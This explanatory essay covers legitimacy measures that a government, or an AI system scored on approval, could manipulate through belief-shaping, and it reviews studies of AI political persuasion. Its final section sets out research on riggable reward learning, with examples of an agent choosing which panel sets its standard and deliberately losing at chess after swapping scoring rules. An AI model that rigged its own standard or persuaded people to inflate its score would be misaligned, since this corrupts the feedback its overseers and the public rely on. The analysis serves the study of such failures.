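# Legitimacy measures that resist belief-shaping by the government they measure

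## How a government can raise its approval without governing better

Political legitimacy is the right to rule, or the belief among the ruled that their rulers have it. Governments care about it because it makes ruling easier. People who think a tax is rightful, for example, mostly pay it without being forced to. Political scientists care about legitimacy for much the same reason, and have spent decades trying to measure it. The crudest measure is raw approval, the share of people who say they support whoever governs them, with no correction for how they came to say so.

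A government can raise its approval rating by running better hospitals or by changing what people think of the hospitals they already have, and the poll figure looks the same either way. Scholars have proposed several replacements for raw approval: statistics on outcomes such as infant deaths, polls controlled by an independent body, estimates of what people would think if the government had left their opinions alone, surveys of citizens who have first studied the issues, and the more philosophical standard of what people would want if they knew everything relevant. The government may be able to manipulate these measures too, so each has to be checked for that. The same applies to an AI system that manages a city's budget and is scored on residents' satisfaction. "Governing system" here means anything that rules or administers and is scored on it.

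### Belief in the right to rule, and attempts to measure it

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. A ruler has it if people regard the ruler's commands as binding, whether or not they are right to, and whether they do so out of respect for custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader or trust in legal procedure. This is descriptive legitimacy, the fact that people believe a governing system has the right to rule. A system has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right, or if people have good reason to accept it. Either kind can exist without the other. A dictator whom children learn to adore at school may have a great deal of descriptive legitimacy and no normative legitimacy. A fair and competent transitional government may have the right to rule even though hardly anyone believes it does.

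The word "legitimacy" has its roots in democratic theory, and Gerschewski (2018), in *Legitimacy in Autocracies*, asks whether it makes sense to apply it to autocracies. Autocrats behave as if it does, since they justify their rule by religion, ethnicity or ideology and try to win a following.

Researchers who compare legitimacy across countries mostly measure the descriptive kind, since beliefs leave evidence they can count. Gilley (2006), in *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy*, built an index for 72 countries with 83 per cent of the world's population. Gilley defines a state as more legitimate the more its citizens treat it as rightfully holding and exercising power. Their support has to come from a public point of view, so backing the regime because it is creating jobs counts, but backing it just because you have a job doesn't.

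Gilley split legitimacy into three parts and measured them with nine indicators. Views of legality are opinions on whether the state follows the rules, which Gilley measured with survey questions about human rights, the police and the civil service. Views of justification are opinions on whether the state's power fits shared moral ideas. For these, Gilley used three survey questions about the political system and the share of protests that were violent. Acts of consent are voting and paying taxes that are fairly easy to dodge. Gilley put all the indicators on a scale from 0 to 10. In the weighted version, justification counts for half and the other two parts for a quarter each, partly because justification had the strongest correlation with a World Bank measure of political stability (0.62, against 0.31 for consent and 0.20 for legality).

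Denmark came first overall with 7.62 and Russia last with 2.27. China came 13th, ahead of Britain and France. On the survey answers alone, the four highest scores went to Egypt (8.64), China (8.50), Jordan (8.39) and Tanzania (8.27), all above Denmark's 8.20. When Gilley added the indicators of conduct and applied the weights, Egypt dropped to 5.01 and 40th place, while China kept most of its score.

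Egyptians under Hosni Mubarak may have admired their police and civil servants, thought it wise to say they did, or heard little but praise for them since primary school. Egypt's score is compatible with all three explanations. Gilley remarks that the definition of legitimacy implies citizens who can make autonomous judgements, but the index includes no test of whether they can.

A newer approach treats legitimacy as a match between the claims rulers make for their right to rule and the values and preferences of the people they rule. Tannenberg (2023) takes this approach in *Legitimacy as Congruence*, a working paper from the V-Dem Institute, which collects experts' ratings of political regimes. Tannenberg argues that existing measures suffer from three biases: a normative one, a behavioural one and one that comes from self-censorship. As the labels suggest, researchers can build their own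 view of what a legitimate state should look like into a measure, infer belief from behaviour that has other causes, or trust answers from people who are censoring themselves.

Rulers can make their claims match what people value by changing either the claims or the values. Tannenberg calls these rulers' "menus" and citizens' "appetites", and a ruler with enough time and no competitors can change what citizens want.

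### The loop

It helps to go through how an approval score comes about.

1. The governing system acts. It repairs a water main, say, or commissions a television series about the heroic water ministry.
2. The act changes people's conditions, or it changes what they hear about their conditions.
3. People form opinions from what they live through and what they hear.
4. Somebody asks for those opinions, and people answer, truthfully or otherwise.
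5. Somebody records the answers, adds them up and publishes a number.
6. The governing system reads the number and does more of whatever raised it. Citizens read the number too.

The loop is the path by which a governing system's actions change the people or instruments that score it, and so change its score. The measurement channel is the chain of people, instruments and records through which an opinion or a fact becomes a reported number. It includes asking, answering, recording and publishing.

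A government can raise its measured approval by changing the facts, people's beliefs, or the answers and records. Suppose a city's water supply keeps failing. The government can mend the pipes, or it can blame saboteurs in newspapers and schools until residents sincerely think the ministry is doing well under attack. The second approach is belief-shaping, which means changing what people sincerely believe or want through censorship, schooling, propaganda or persuasion. A resident who is furious about the water may also tell a pollster she is satisfied because she suspects he talks to the police. This is preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for giving a false answer about one's own opinion, out of fear or for advantage. If she tells the truth, an official can still alter the file or drop her district from the sample. This is tampering, which means changing the reported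 number without changing the fact or the opinion behind it.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. When respondents hide their opinions or officials alter the results, the true opinions still exist, and a secret ballot or an honest clerk can recover them. Belief-shaping changes the opinion itself, so there is no hidden one to recover. The resident who believes in the saboteurs will say so even in an anonymous poll run by honest people. Simply banning governments from shaping beliefs won't work, because that would also ban truthful leaflets about vaccines. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that acceptance does not count when the power it is supposed to justify has produced it, but an ordinary survey doesn't record where an opinion came from.

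### Goodhart's law and 100 units of effort

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The better-known, broader version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Approval is a proxy for good government, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Goodhart's law implies that the harder a government tries to raise its approval, the less reliably approval will indicate how well it governs.

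A toy example gives the mechanism. A government has 100 units of effort to divide between services (*s*) and persuasion (*p*), and its approval is

$$A = 40 + 0.1s + 0.3p, \qquad s + p = 100.$$

Approval is 50 if all the effort goes into services and 70 if it all goes into persuasion. Each unit of effort moved from services to persuasion loses 0.1 points of approval from services and gains 0.3 from persuasion. An optimizer, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that searches for whatever raises a given score most, will therefore stop improving services altogether if the score is approval. A cabinet can do this without malice. If each quarter it gives more money to whatever polled well last quarter, it will reach the same result by trial and error, and its members may never notice.

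The example also shows why approval can look like a good measure at first. Suppose that by custom every government spends 20 of its 100 units on persuasion, and that governments differ only in how they split the other 80 between services and waste. Approval then ranges from 46 for the most wasteful government to 54 for the least wasteful, and a researcher who compares them will correctly find that better services go with higher approval. If the custom breaks down and governments divide their budgets as they please, those that spend all 100 units on services and persuasion have an approval of 70 − 0.2*s*, so the better their services, the lower their approval.

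These numbers are invented, and the all-or-nothing result assumes that persuasion never loses its effect. If the first 30 units of persuasion add 0.3 points each and later ones add only 0.05, the best policy is 30 units of persuasion and 70 of services, for an approval of 56. Citizens would then have much less to complain about. The severity of the problem in practice therefore depends on how strongly persuasion moves opinion and how soon its effect weakens, and there is some evidence on both.

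### Ratings that feed back into opinion

A government can use its own approval rating as an inexpensive means of persuasion. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Popularity*, report experiments in four surveys they fielded in Russia between November 2020 and September 2021. Vladimir Putin's approval was then somewhat above 60 per cent, a clear majority but far below the 80-odd per cent of the years after the annexation of Crimea. The researchers could therefore present the same figure favourably or unfavourably without deceiving anyone. They told some respondents that a strong and stable majority supported Putin, and others that many Russians did but that his rating was lower than in recent years. A control group received neither message.

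The unflattering version cut support by 6 to 11 percentage points. The flattering one had no significant effect, perhaps because most Russians already assumed Putin was popular. To check whether people had changed their minds or only their answers, Buckley and colleagues added a list experiment to the largest survey. This question format lets people express support without individually admitting to it. The drop was similar, so they conclude that it was sincere. A ruler whom everyone already thinks popular may therefore gain little from publishing another good rating, but may keep several points of real support by keeping a bad one out of the news.

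Arbuzova (2026), in *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?*, asked 1,603 Russian voters to judge a hypothetical government formed after an upcoming election. Some learned that turnout had been low (38 per cent) and others that it had been high (66 per cent). Half of each group also learned that the leading party had won 72 per cent of the vote. A control group learned nothing about the result. Low turnout lowered trust in the government by 0.77 points on a ten-point scale, and high turnout raised it by 0.68. Learning the vote share had no significant additional effect, possibly because it surprised nobody. The average respondent remembered the party winning 65 per cent in the last election.

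The change came entirely from supporters of the ruling party, United Russia. There was no change among opposition supporters or people who thought that irregularities in the count were common. Published results seem to influence people who are already inclined to believe the publisher, which limits this kind of belief-shaping, though the limit matters less to a government with a large following. And since the government was hypothetical, respondents had nothing to gain or lose by saying they trusted or distrusted it.

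Turnout is one of the nine components of Gilley's index. A government that inflated its turnout figure could raise its score both directly and through the trust that the figure creates among its own voters.

### What conversational AI does to political opinions

Persuasion used to require many people to do the persuading. Much of the recent work on whether AI changes this comes from a group around Kobi Hackenburg at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average set-up, moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation.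 The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

Packing the conversation with factual claims helped most, while tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. Extra training for persuasiveness raised a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. The more persuasive set-ups also made more false claims. Nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 per cent on average. Yet a model told outright to fabricate information was no more convincing. Forbidding a governing system to lie would be worthwhile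 for other reasons, but it would probably leave most of this persuasive power in place.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with human persuaders in two experiments, which tested seven models on 19,145 participants. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points, while the researchers put the effect of a campaign advertisement at about 6. The models in that experiment agreed to persuade every time.

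Expert persuaders are a harder test for AI than advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed against people who persuade competitively or professionally. Among them were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had picked the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Coaching them on the AI's methods narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, so its advantage appears to come from how much information it can deliver.

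Opinions on single policies are easier to change than opinions on politicians, and approval of a government is presumably more like an opinion on a politician. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that before the 2024 American election, a chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump towards Kamala Harris by almost four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts reached ten points. About one respondent in 25 in the United States changed their stated voting intention, and about one in ten in the other two countries. These effects are smaller than the ones on policy, at least for the Americans, who had had years to make up their minds about Trump, as people usually have about their own government.

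Persuasion can also shift measures based on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies, with 14,779 participants in Britain, in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions under their real names. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. Signing a petition is a small act, and the result may not hold for larger ones such as paying taxes. But a government judged on turnout or other acts of consent could still use persuasion to raise its score, though it would need somewhat different methods from those that best change attitudes.

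A field experiment from November 2026 provides contrary evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of those had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that there is no sign of superhuman persuasion outside the laboratory, even though every campaign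 and intelligence agency in the world has access to these systems.

The survey experiments paid participants for their attention, which makes them a poor model of an election campaign. A campaign has to rely on voters choosing to talk to its chatbot, and most probably won't. The experiments may be a fair model of a state that can require people to listen. A government runs the schools and the benefits office, and in some countries the evening news, and it can keep trying to persuade people for far longer than eight weeks. However, people who resent having to listen may become harder to persuade, and experiments on paid volunteers provide little evidence about that.

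## Does acceptance count when power has produced it?

Suppose a government has run the schools and the evening news for forty years, and nearly everyone now sincerely believes it has the right to rule. An accurate poll would show near-total support, but philosophers disagree about whether such support should count toward the government's legitimacy.

### Williams's two principles

Bernard Williams thought acceptance shouldn't count when power has produced it. In the posthumous essays of *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he begins with what he calls the first political question of how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A state can secure order by terrorising everybody, but then people need protection from the state. Williams therefore adds the basic legitimation demand that a state offer an acceptable justification of its power to every person over whom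 it claims authority.

Ancient Sparta offered no justification of its power to the Helots, the people it held in slavery. Spartan officials openly regarded them as enemies, and in at least one period renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. Williams treats this as a war inside the state's borders, and the Helots' revolts as attempts to fight back. Most states, by contrast, tell people that resistance would be wrong, and so claim to be something other than an occupying army. Williams argues that this claim creates the demand for a justification. The demand is therefore part of politics itself and doesn't need a moral theory to support it.

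Under Williams's critical theory principle, acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power that needs justifying produced the acceptance. If Sparta had taught the Helots to accept that they deserved their place, it would seem to have met the demand for a justification, but the principle would discount their acceptance. Williams thinks the principle is sound but says the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "produced by" power, and most of the later argument is about that question.

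Williams had described a test in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagines disadvantaged people asking how they came to hold their current beliefs. They learned from instructors that the system is just, but the instructors' authority depends on the system being just. The question is whether they have any independent way to check the instructors. If they discover that they accept the claim only because of somebody's power, they have no reason to go on accepting it. The test is counterfactual because it concerns what people would believe if they understood where their beliefs came from.

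Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, takes Williams to be asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. This differs from asking whether they would still accept them if they understood how their acceptance was produced, and the two questions can have different answers. A woman whose royal school taught her to revere the king might stop once she understood how it had shaped her beliefs. But she might have revered him even if she had never gone there, because he ended a famine.

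Newey doubts that there is a clear answer to whether a citizen would accept the regime if she hadn't been indoctrinated. Her life could have gone in many ways, and she accepts the regime in only some of them. Schools also make children learn Boyle's law, which says that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks, and nobody thinks this makes belief in the law suspect. Newey expects people to answer the question about the citizen according to whether they already like the regime.

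The first objection is less damaging to a measure than to a philosophical definition. Medical researchers can't say what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug either, so they compare averages. But that takes a control group, which a country that has had one school system for forty years usually lacks. Boyle's law is also a poor example, because a pupil can check it with a syringe and a pressure gauge. Williams asks about this kind of independent check, which is much harder to find for a ruler's right to rule.

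### The case for counting it

Weber expected every privileged group to develop a myth of its natural superiority, and everyone else to accept it as long as the distribution of power stayed stable. He cared whether people obeyed out of belief or out of fear or calculation.

Cozzaglio and Greene (2019), in *Can power be self‐legitimating?*, draw a standard for judging rulers from this. Rulers' actions must fit the community's values and its accepted way of justifying power, and the people they rule must see that they fit. Rulers fail if they coerce people for ends that conflict with those values, or if they neglect how their power looks to the public. Neither condition forbids rulers from having instilled the values themselves, so power can produce its own acceptance and still be legitimate.

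There are good reasons to count acceptance even when power has produced it. Greene argued in earlier work that political stability with little brutality or intimidation has moral value, even where the regime is neither liberal nor democratic. *From right to might, and back* (2025) adds that people have a reason not to comply with an institution that fails to convince them of its right to rule, even if it meets philosophers' standards. Nobody forms political values from nothing, so if growing up under a government disqualified people's support for it, hardly anyone's support for any government would count.

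Cozzaglio and Greene also argue that Williams isn't entitled to his principle. He is a political realist, meaning a philosopher who wants political standards to come from the nature of politics and not from a prior moral theory. They see three ways in which he could defend the principle:

- He could say that it is wrong to use power to influence people's beliefs and values. But that is a moral claim of the kind realists have given up.
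- He could say that a relationship in which power produces its own acceptance is not a political one. But this is circular, since it assumes his account of politics over Weber's.
- He could show that a state which violates the principle has not answered the first political question. They think this would be very hard to do, and a state that manufactures consent may after all keep excellent order.

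The Weberian standard is stricter than it looks. A government that lets the water supply fail and blames saboteurs violates the first condition, because its conduct does not fit what residents value, whatever they think of that conduct. But a government may also change what residents want, which Tannenberg describes as altering the appetite to suit the menu. If it teaches them to value sacrifice above running water, it satisfies both conditions. The standard therefore rules out governments that mislead people about the facts, but not those that change what people want.

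### Knowledge or domination

Williams meant his principle to detect domination, including its subtler forms. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) argues that the principle is about knowledge. Someone who trusts her rulers only because they taught her to is reasoning in a circle, so her grounds for trusting them are defective even if no one is dominating her.

Aytac imagines a country of insiders and outsiders. The ruler discriminates against the outsiders, which makes the insiders identify strongly with the ruler and accept the ruler's claim to power out of loyalty. Their acceptance fails Williams's test because the ruler's power has produced it. Yet the ruler has not coerced them, and may well share their bias. Aytac compares the insiders to a citizen who hears that the police have arrested an attacker and grows careless about other dangers. The arrest has influenced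 her beliefs, but nobody has coerced her.

Aytac adds a condition to bring the principle back into line with Williams's theory. Acceptance fails to count only if rulers also exercised the power that produced it, directly or indirectly, over the people who do the accepting. Acceptance produced by indoctrination in compulsory schools would still not count, nor would support that depends on censorship, but the insiders' loyalty would. Williams held that legitimacy comes in degrees, so Aytac can call such a state partially legitimate.

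The amendment would make a poor rule for a measure. A government could persecute a minority to win approval from the majority, and the measure would still count that approval. Aytac's point about knowledge is more useful. People consult a poll for evidence about a government, and an answer that the government itself supplied is weak evidence, whether or not it used force. An AI system that governed could win people over by conversation alone, so a principle about coercive power might never apply to it.

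### Rossi's critical responsiveness

Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, bases a standard of legitimacy on the same point about knowledge. Rossi agrees with Cozzaglio and Greene that the first two defences of Williams fail, and takes up the third. To judge whether a state has answered the first political question, people must be able to tell political order from a war that one side has quietly won. Power that generates its own support distorts the understanding they need to do so. Rossi suggests that apartheid in South Africa may have seemed like ordinary rule to a sizeable part of the population. If that is right, the principle follows from what people need to know about their own politics, without a moral premise. Rossi also extends the principle to power without coercion.

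In this procedure, researchers first measure responsiveness, the match between how a government rules and what the people under it value. Political scientists already do this, usually by comparing public opinion with policy. Researchers then examine how people came to hold the beliefs that support the regime, and discard any that the regime's own power produced. Computer scientists have formalized a similar requirement for machines that can influence their own scores.

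Rossi explains the second step by analogy with academic publishing. A scholar may in principle be the best critic of her own paper, but a journal editor would be reckless to rely knowingly on a referee's report written by the scholar herself. The editor can discard the report without finding a mistake in it, because self-refereeing tends not to give accurate results.

Aytac and Rossi (2023) explain in *Ideology Critique without Morality* why rulers are poor judges of their own legitimacy. People tend to believe information that suits their group's position, a habit psychologists call politically motivated reasoning. Those at the top of a hierarchy are therefore likely to believe, often sincerely, that they have a right to be there, and they have the means to spread that belief to everyone below. If fathers run a society and teach their children that fathers have everyone's best interests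 at heart, the popularity of that belief is weak evidence that it is true.

Discarding a belief because a regime planted it may look like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a claim has no good arguments behind it because it came from a bad source. Rossi avoids the fallacy by concluding only that the regime has lost one support, which leaves open whether it has better ones. Similarly, an editor who throws out a review that someone wrote of their own paper learns nothing about the paper's quality, and another referee may still recommend it. A measure that follows Rossi should therefore treat discarded support as missing data, because counting it as opposition would commit the fallacy.

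Rossi also has to explain why the remaining support should count in a regime's favour, since a belief can be unjustified even if power did not produce it. Rossi suggests, as a question for further research, that people who live under a power are best placed to understand its effects, and that their verdict is the most cautious one to rely on once the distortions are removed.

### Could anyone carry it out?

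Rossi looks to social science to trace the history of beliefs. Researchers can study that history directly, or they can treat a story's poor fit with the evidence as a warning about its history. Historical and ethnographic evidence easily debunked the official stories about ethnic origins under apartheid, for example. Most cases are less clear, because history and culture obscure the role of power. In many countries, state universities are also the main employers of these researchers. If a government appoints the people who certify its support as genuine, their judgment is open to the same doubt as the support itself. Newey calls this a power loop, in which an authority's attempt to legitimate itself is an exercise of the power in question.

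Researchers also have to know whose power to look for. Sleat (2025), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, points out that almost every political group today accuses another of oppressing it, and that Rossi's approach has no way to decide between these accusations. Rossi would prefer to give the findings to the people concerned, to inform their own thinking, because experts often have a stake in the hierarchy they study. That worry is sensible, but someone still has to decide which answers a measure should exclude.

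Another difficulty is that the history of how a society came to hold a belief doesn't show why each poll respondent holds it. Two neighbours may both think the revolution was justified, one because the textbook said so and the other because she remembers what came before. Experiments that expose some people to a message and not others can estimate how much it changed the average opinion, but can't identify whose opinions it changed.

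It is also unclear how much official influence should disqualify a belief. Rossi would discard only beliefs with "significant" flaws and sets no threshold, arguing that theories of reliable belief leave it open. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose 80 of 100 people support the government. Researchers somehow establish that, for 50 of these supporters, official influence accounts for at least a quarter of their support, and that for 10 of those 50 it accounts for at least three-quarters. A three-quarters threshold removes the 10, leaving 70 supporters among 90 people, or 78 per cent. A one-quarter threshold removes all 50, leaving 30 supporters among 50 people, or 60 per cent.

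A government that knew the cut-off could keep its influence just below it, or work through friendly newspapers and churches to make the source of people's beliefs harder to trace. Williams's wording doesn't prevent this, because if power has to be the sole reason for a belief, the cut-off is in effect 100 per cent, and a government can get under it by giving people one good reason that doesn't depend on its power.

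A very low cut-off might leave nothing to count, since most people learned what they think about government from parents, teachers and broadcasters who grew up under the same institutions. Rossi accepts this, and also that such beliefs are often faultless. The filter should therefore be stricter where power is more unequal. Stories about family values deserve particular suspicion in a patriarchal society, as do stories about private property in a capitalist one. A more equal society tends to distort its members' beliefs less. Rossi calls this roughly an argument against hierarchy on grounds of knowledge, and is happy for it to call many states and families into question.

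Sleat thinks this makes the approach too blunt. Any belief that justifies a hierarchy necessarily favours the people at the top. If their interest in the belief is enough to discredit it, every hierarchy fails the test, and the test can't separate a decent government from a vicious one. Sleat also argues that a suspect belief may still be justified, because people with an interest in a conclusion don't always reason badly, and some self-serving beliefs are true. When we say that a parent who refuses to believe his child is taking drugs is deceiving himself, we mean partly that he is wrong. A critic who blames motivated reasoning for a belief in someone's right to rule would likewise have to show that the belief is mistaken, and philosophers don't agree on what would make such a belief mistaken.

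Finally, Sleat finds it odd for a realist to want to purge politics of the influence of power. Rossi answers that the aim is to find out how far people can reduce that influence, and that nobody expects to eliminate it. Rossi thinks that Sleat, like Weber, assumes that social order requires hierarchy, and that realists ought to test this assumption.

The refereeing analogy answers part of Sleat's objection. An editor is right to set aside a referee report written by the paper's own author without first proving it wrong. But the editor can then send the paper to someone else, whereas researchers cannot survey citizens who grew up outside all of their country's institutions. Rossi's appeal to degrees of inequality also helps answer the complaint that every hierarchy fails the test, since it lets researchers rank countries by how unequally power is distributed. However, they hardly need the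 survey once they have that ranking, and their index measures equality more than legitimacy.

Aytac and Rossi have another example, which suggests a less drastic rule. A good maths teacher has authority over her pupils, but she shows them how to solve the problems, and in time they can do without her. A teacher who gets pupils to believe the answers mainly on her say-so is doing something wrong. By analogy, a belief that came from the government could count if people had the means to check it, such as rival newspapers or open archives. A truthful leaflet about vaccines would pass, but the story about saboteurs at the waterworks would fail once someone checked it honestly. This rule would be easier to apply than Rossi's, because finding out whether the archives are open takes less work than tracing where a belief came from. But it works best for matters of fact, such as whether the ministry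 mended the water main. Residents can't look up whether they owe the ministry obedience for the repair.

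## A formal test of whether a system can steer its own measure

A government that can't dictate the public's verdict may still be able to influence it by deciding which members of the public to ask, when to ask them, or whether to ask at all. Academic refereeing has a similar weakness. Rossi's editor won't let a scholar referee her own paper, but many journals let authors suggest referees, and an author with friends in the field can get nearly the same result by suggesting them.

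Computer scientists ran into this problem with AI systems that learn their goals from people. The goals take the form of a reward function, a rule that gives a score to every possible course of events. Good rules are hard to write, so programmers often have the system learn one from human feedback, usually before it starts acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a system learns and acts at the same time, so that its actions can affect the feedback. Governments are always in this position, because they can't stop governing while citizens decide what they want. The reward function corresponds to the standard by which citizens judge a government.

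### Two citizen panels

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer decides the career, and banking brings rewards more easily. The same structure fits a city government that has to find out how residents want it to run the waterworks. The government asks either a north panel or a south panel of citizens, and the answer becomes its standard. The easy standard is to answer every complaint within a week, and the government will score 10 on it. The hard standard is to keep the water running, and the government will score 1. These scores reflect how well the government can do on each standard, regardless of which standard is better for residents.

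Suppose the panels always agree, and the government thinks they are as likely to say "easy" as "hard". Whichever panel it asks, it learns something that was already true. The standard is then uninfluenceable, meaning it depends only on facts the government cannot change.

Suppose the panels decide independently, and each is equally likely to say "easy" or "hard". The chance of the easy standard is 50 per cent whichever panel the government asks, so the government can't change the odds. The paper's term for this is "unriggable". But the standard is still "influenceable", because if the north panel would in fact say "easy" and the south panel "hard", the government's choice of panel decides the standard, even though the government doesn't know what either panel would say.

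Finally, suppose the government knows that the north panel will say "easy" and the south panel "hard". It asks the north panel and scores 10 instead of 1. The standard is riggable, since the government can change the standard's expected content through its actions. This isn't really learning, because the government has picked its own standard.

| What the government believes about the panels | Chance of the easy standard if it asks north | Chance if it asks south | The standard is |
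|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| North will say "easy" and south "hard" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

The last two cases may involve identical panels and differ only in what the government knows. To rig the score, the government has to know which panel favours the easy standard, not just that the panels disagree. It could find out through a private survey. If the panels answer independently, the chance that at least one of them favours the easy standard is three in four. A government that can survey both before choosing therefore raises its expected score from 5.5 to 7.75, and a process that allows such a survey is riggable. Whether a measure is safe can thus depend on whether officials pick the panel before or after they see the polling.

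### The definitions in symbols

The system's policy $\pi$ is the rule by which it chooses its actions. The environment $\mu$ includes everything that determines how the world responds to those actions. The prior $\xi$ gives the system's initial probability for each possible environment. A complete history $h_n$ lists all *n* of the system's actions and what it observed after each, and $h_m$ is a history up to some earlier point. After history $h_n$, the learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ that *R* is the right standard.

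The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$, which assigns standards to environments, such that for every standard and every history

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

In words, the world fixes the standard, and the history matters only as evidence about which world this is.

The definition of unriggable uses an average. A standard assigns a number to every history, so one can average standards in the same way as numbers. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R$ be the average standard after history $h_n$. The process is unriggable if, from every starting point $h_m$, the sum

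$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable. Honest inquiry is unriggable in this sense. Looking at a coin will settle whether it shows heads, but nobody can expect beforehand that looking will make heads more likely.

If the panels answer independently, the sum is half the easy standard plus half the hard one, whichever panel the government asks. The standard is nevertheless influenceable. Suppose some rule $\eta$ satisfied the first definition. Once the north panel has said "easy", the easy standard applies for certain, although the south panel might have said either. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both equal 1, so $\eta$ must assign the easy standard to a city where north would say "easy" and south would say "hard". By the same reasoning, once the south panel has said "hard", $\eta$ must assign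 the hard standard to that same city. No rule can assign both, so none satisfies the definition.

### Losing at chess on purpose

A system can sometimes reverse what an unriggable standard rewards. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side. On heads it plays white and scores a point if white wins, and on tails it plays black and scores a point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two scoring rules, but not the sides. The chance that it will want white to win is one half whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But losing deliberately is much easier than winning, so the agent's best plan is to swap the rules and then lose on purpose.

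A political equivalent might be a lottery that assigns a governor one of two provinces and scores him on that province's growth minus the other's. A governor who can get the labels switched before the draw will score well by ruining the province he runs, even though each province is still equally likely to be the one whose growth counts in his favour.

Unriggability doesn't guarantee citizens any part in the process either. A government that thinks a panel is equally likely to say "easy" or "hard" can toss a coin instead of asking the panel, and the expected standard stays the same.

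Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average standard after every complete history. A system's best policy is the same under both processes.

The converse is less reassuring than it sounds, because the larger set may include environments that nobody believes in. In the chess case, it could include one world where the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the rules alone and tails if it swaps them, and another where the reverse holds. The agent sees only one toss, so it can never rule out that the coin depends on its choice. Whatever the agent does, it ends up wanting white to win in the first world and white not to win in the second. The standard now depends on the world alone, which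 makes it formally uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps the rules and throws the game. For the two independent panels, the paper's construction needs some very odd standards. In a city where both panels would say "easy", the standard becomes one and a half times the easy one minus half the hard one, so the government would lose points for keeping the water running. Anyone who certifies a measure as uninfluenceable should therefore list the possible worlds they had in mind.

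Commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guesses that an uninfluenceable standard resembles a medical treatment that has no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one resembles a treatment whose average effect is zero. If a broadcast makes ten residents in a hundred more demanding and ten others less so, it has no average effect but has influenced twenty people. If Carey is right, the experiments that measure average shifts in opinion might detect rigging but couldn't show that a government has influenced nobody.

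### What a riggable standard costs

A system that faces a riggable standard may do things that are worse by every standard it could end up with. Suppose the government again knows that the north panel will say "easy" and the south panel "hard", but consulting north now loses the government one point, whichever standard applies. If it asks north, it scores 10 − 1 = 9 by the easy standard. If it asks south, it scores 1 by the hard standard. It therefore asks north, although asking south would have scored one point more by either standard (10 instead of 9 by the easy one, and 1 instead of 0 by the hard one).

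Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system that maximises its score under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Under a riggable process it may or may not, but the standards can always be relabelled, in a way that preserves averages, so that the best policy does accept such a loss.

They also ran small simulations in which an agent learned by trial and error where to go on a 4-by-3 grid. In terms of panels, the north panel is further away than the south one, the agent loses 0.1 points with every step, and the correct standard is whatever the north panel would say. They compared an ordinary system, which adopts the answer of the first panel it asks, with one that acts on what the north panel *would* say if asked.

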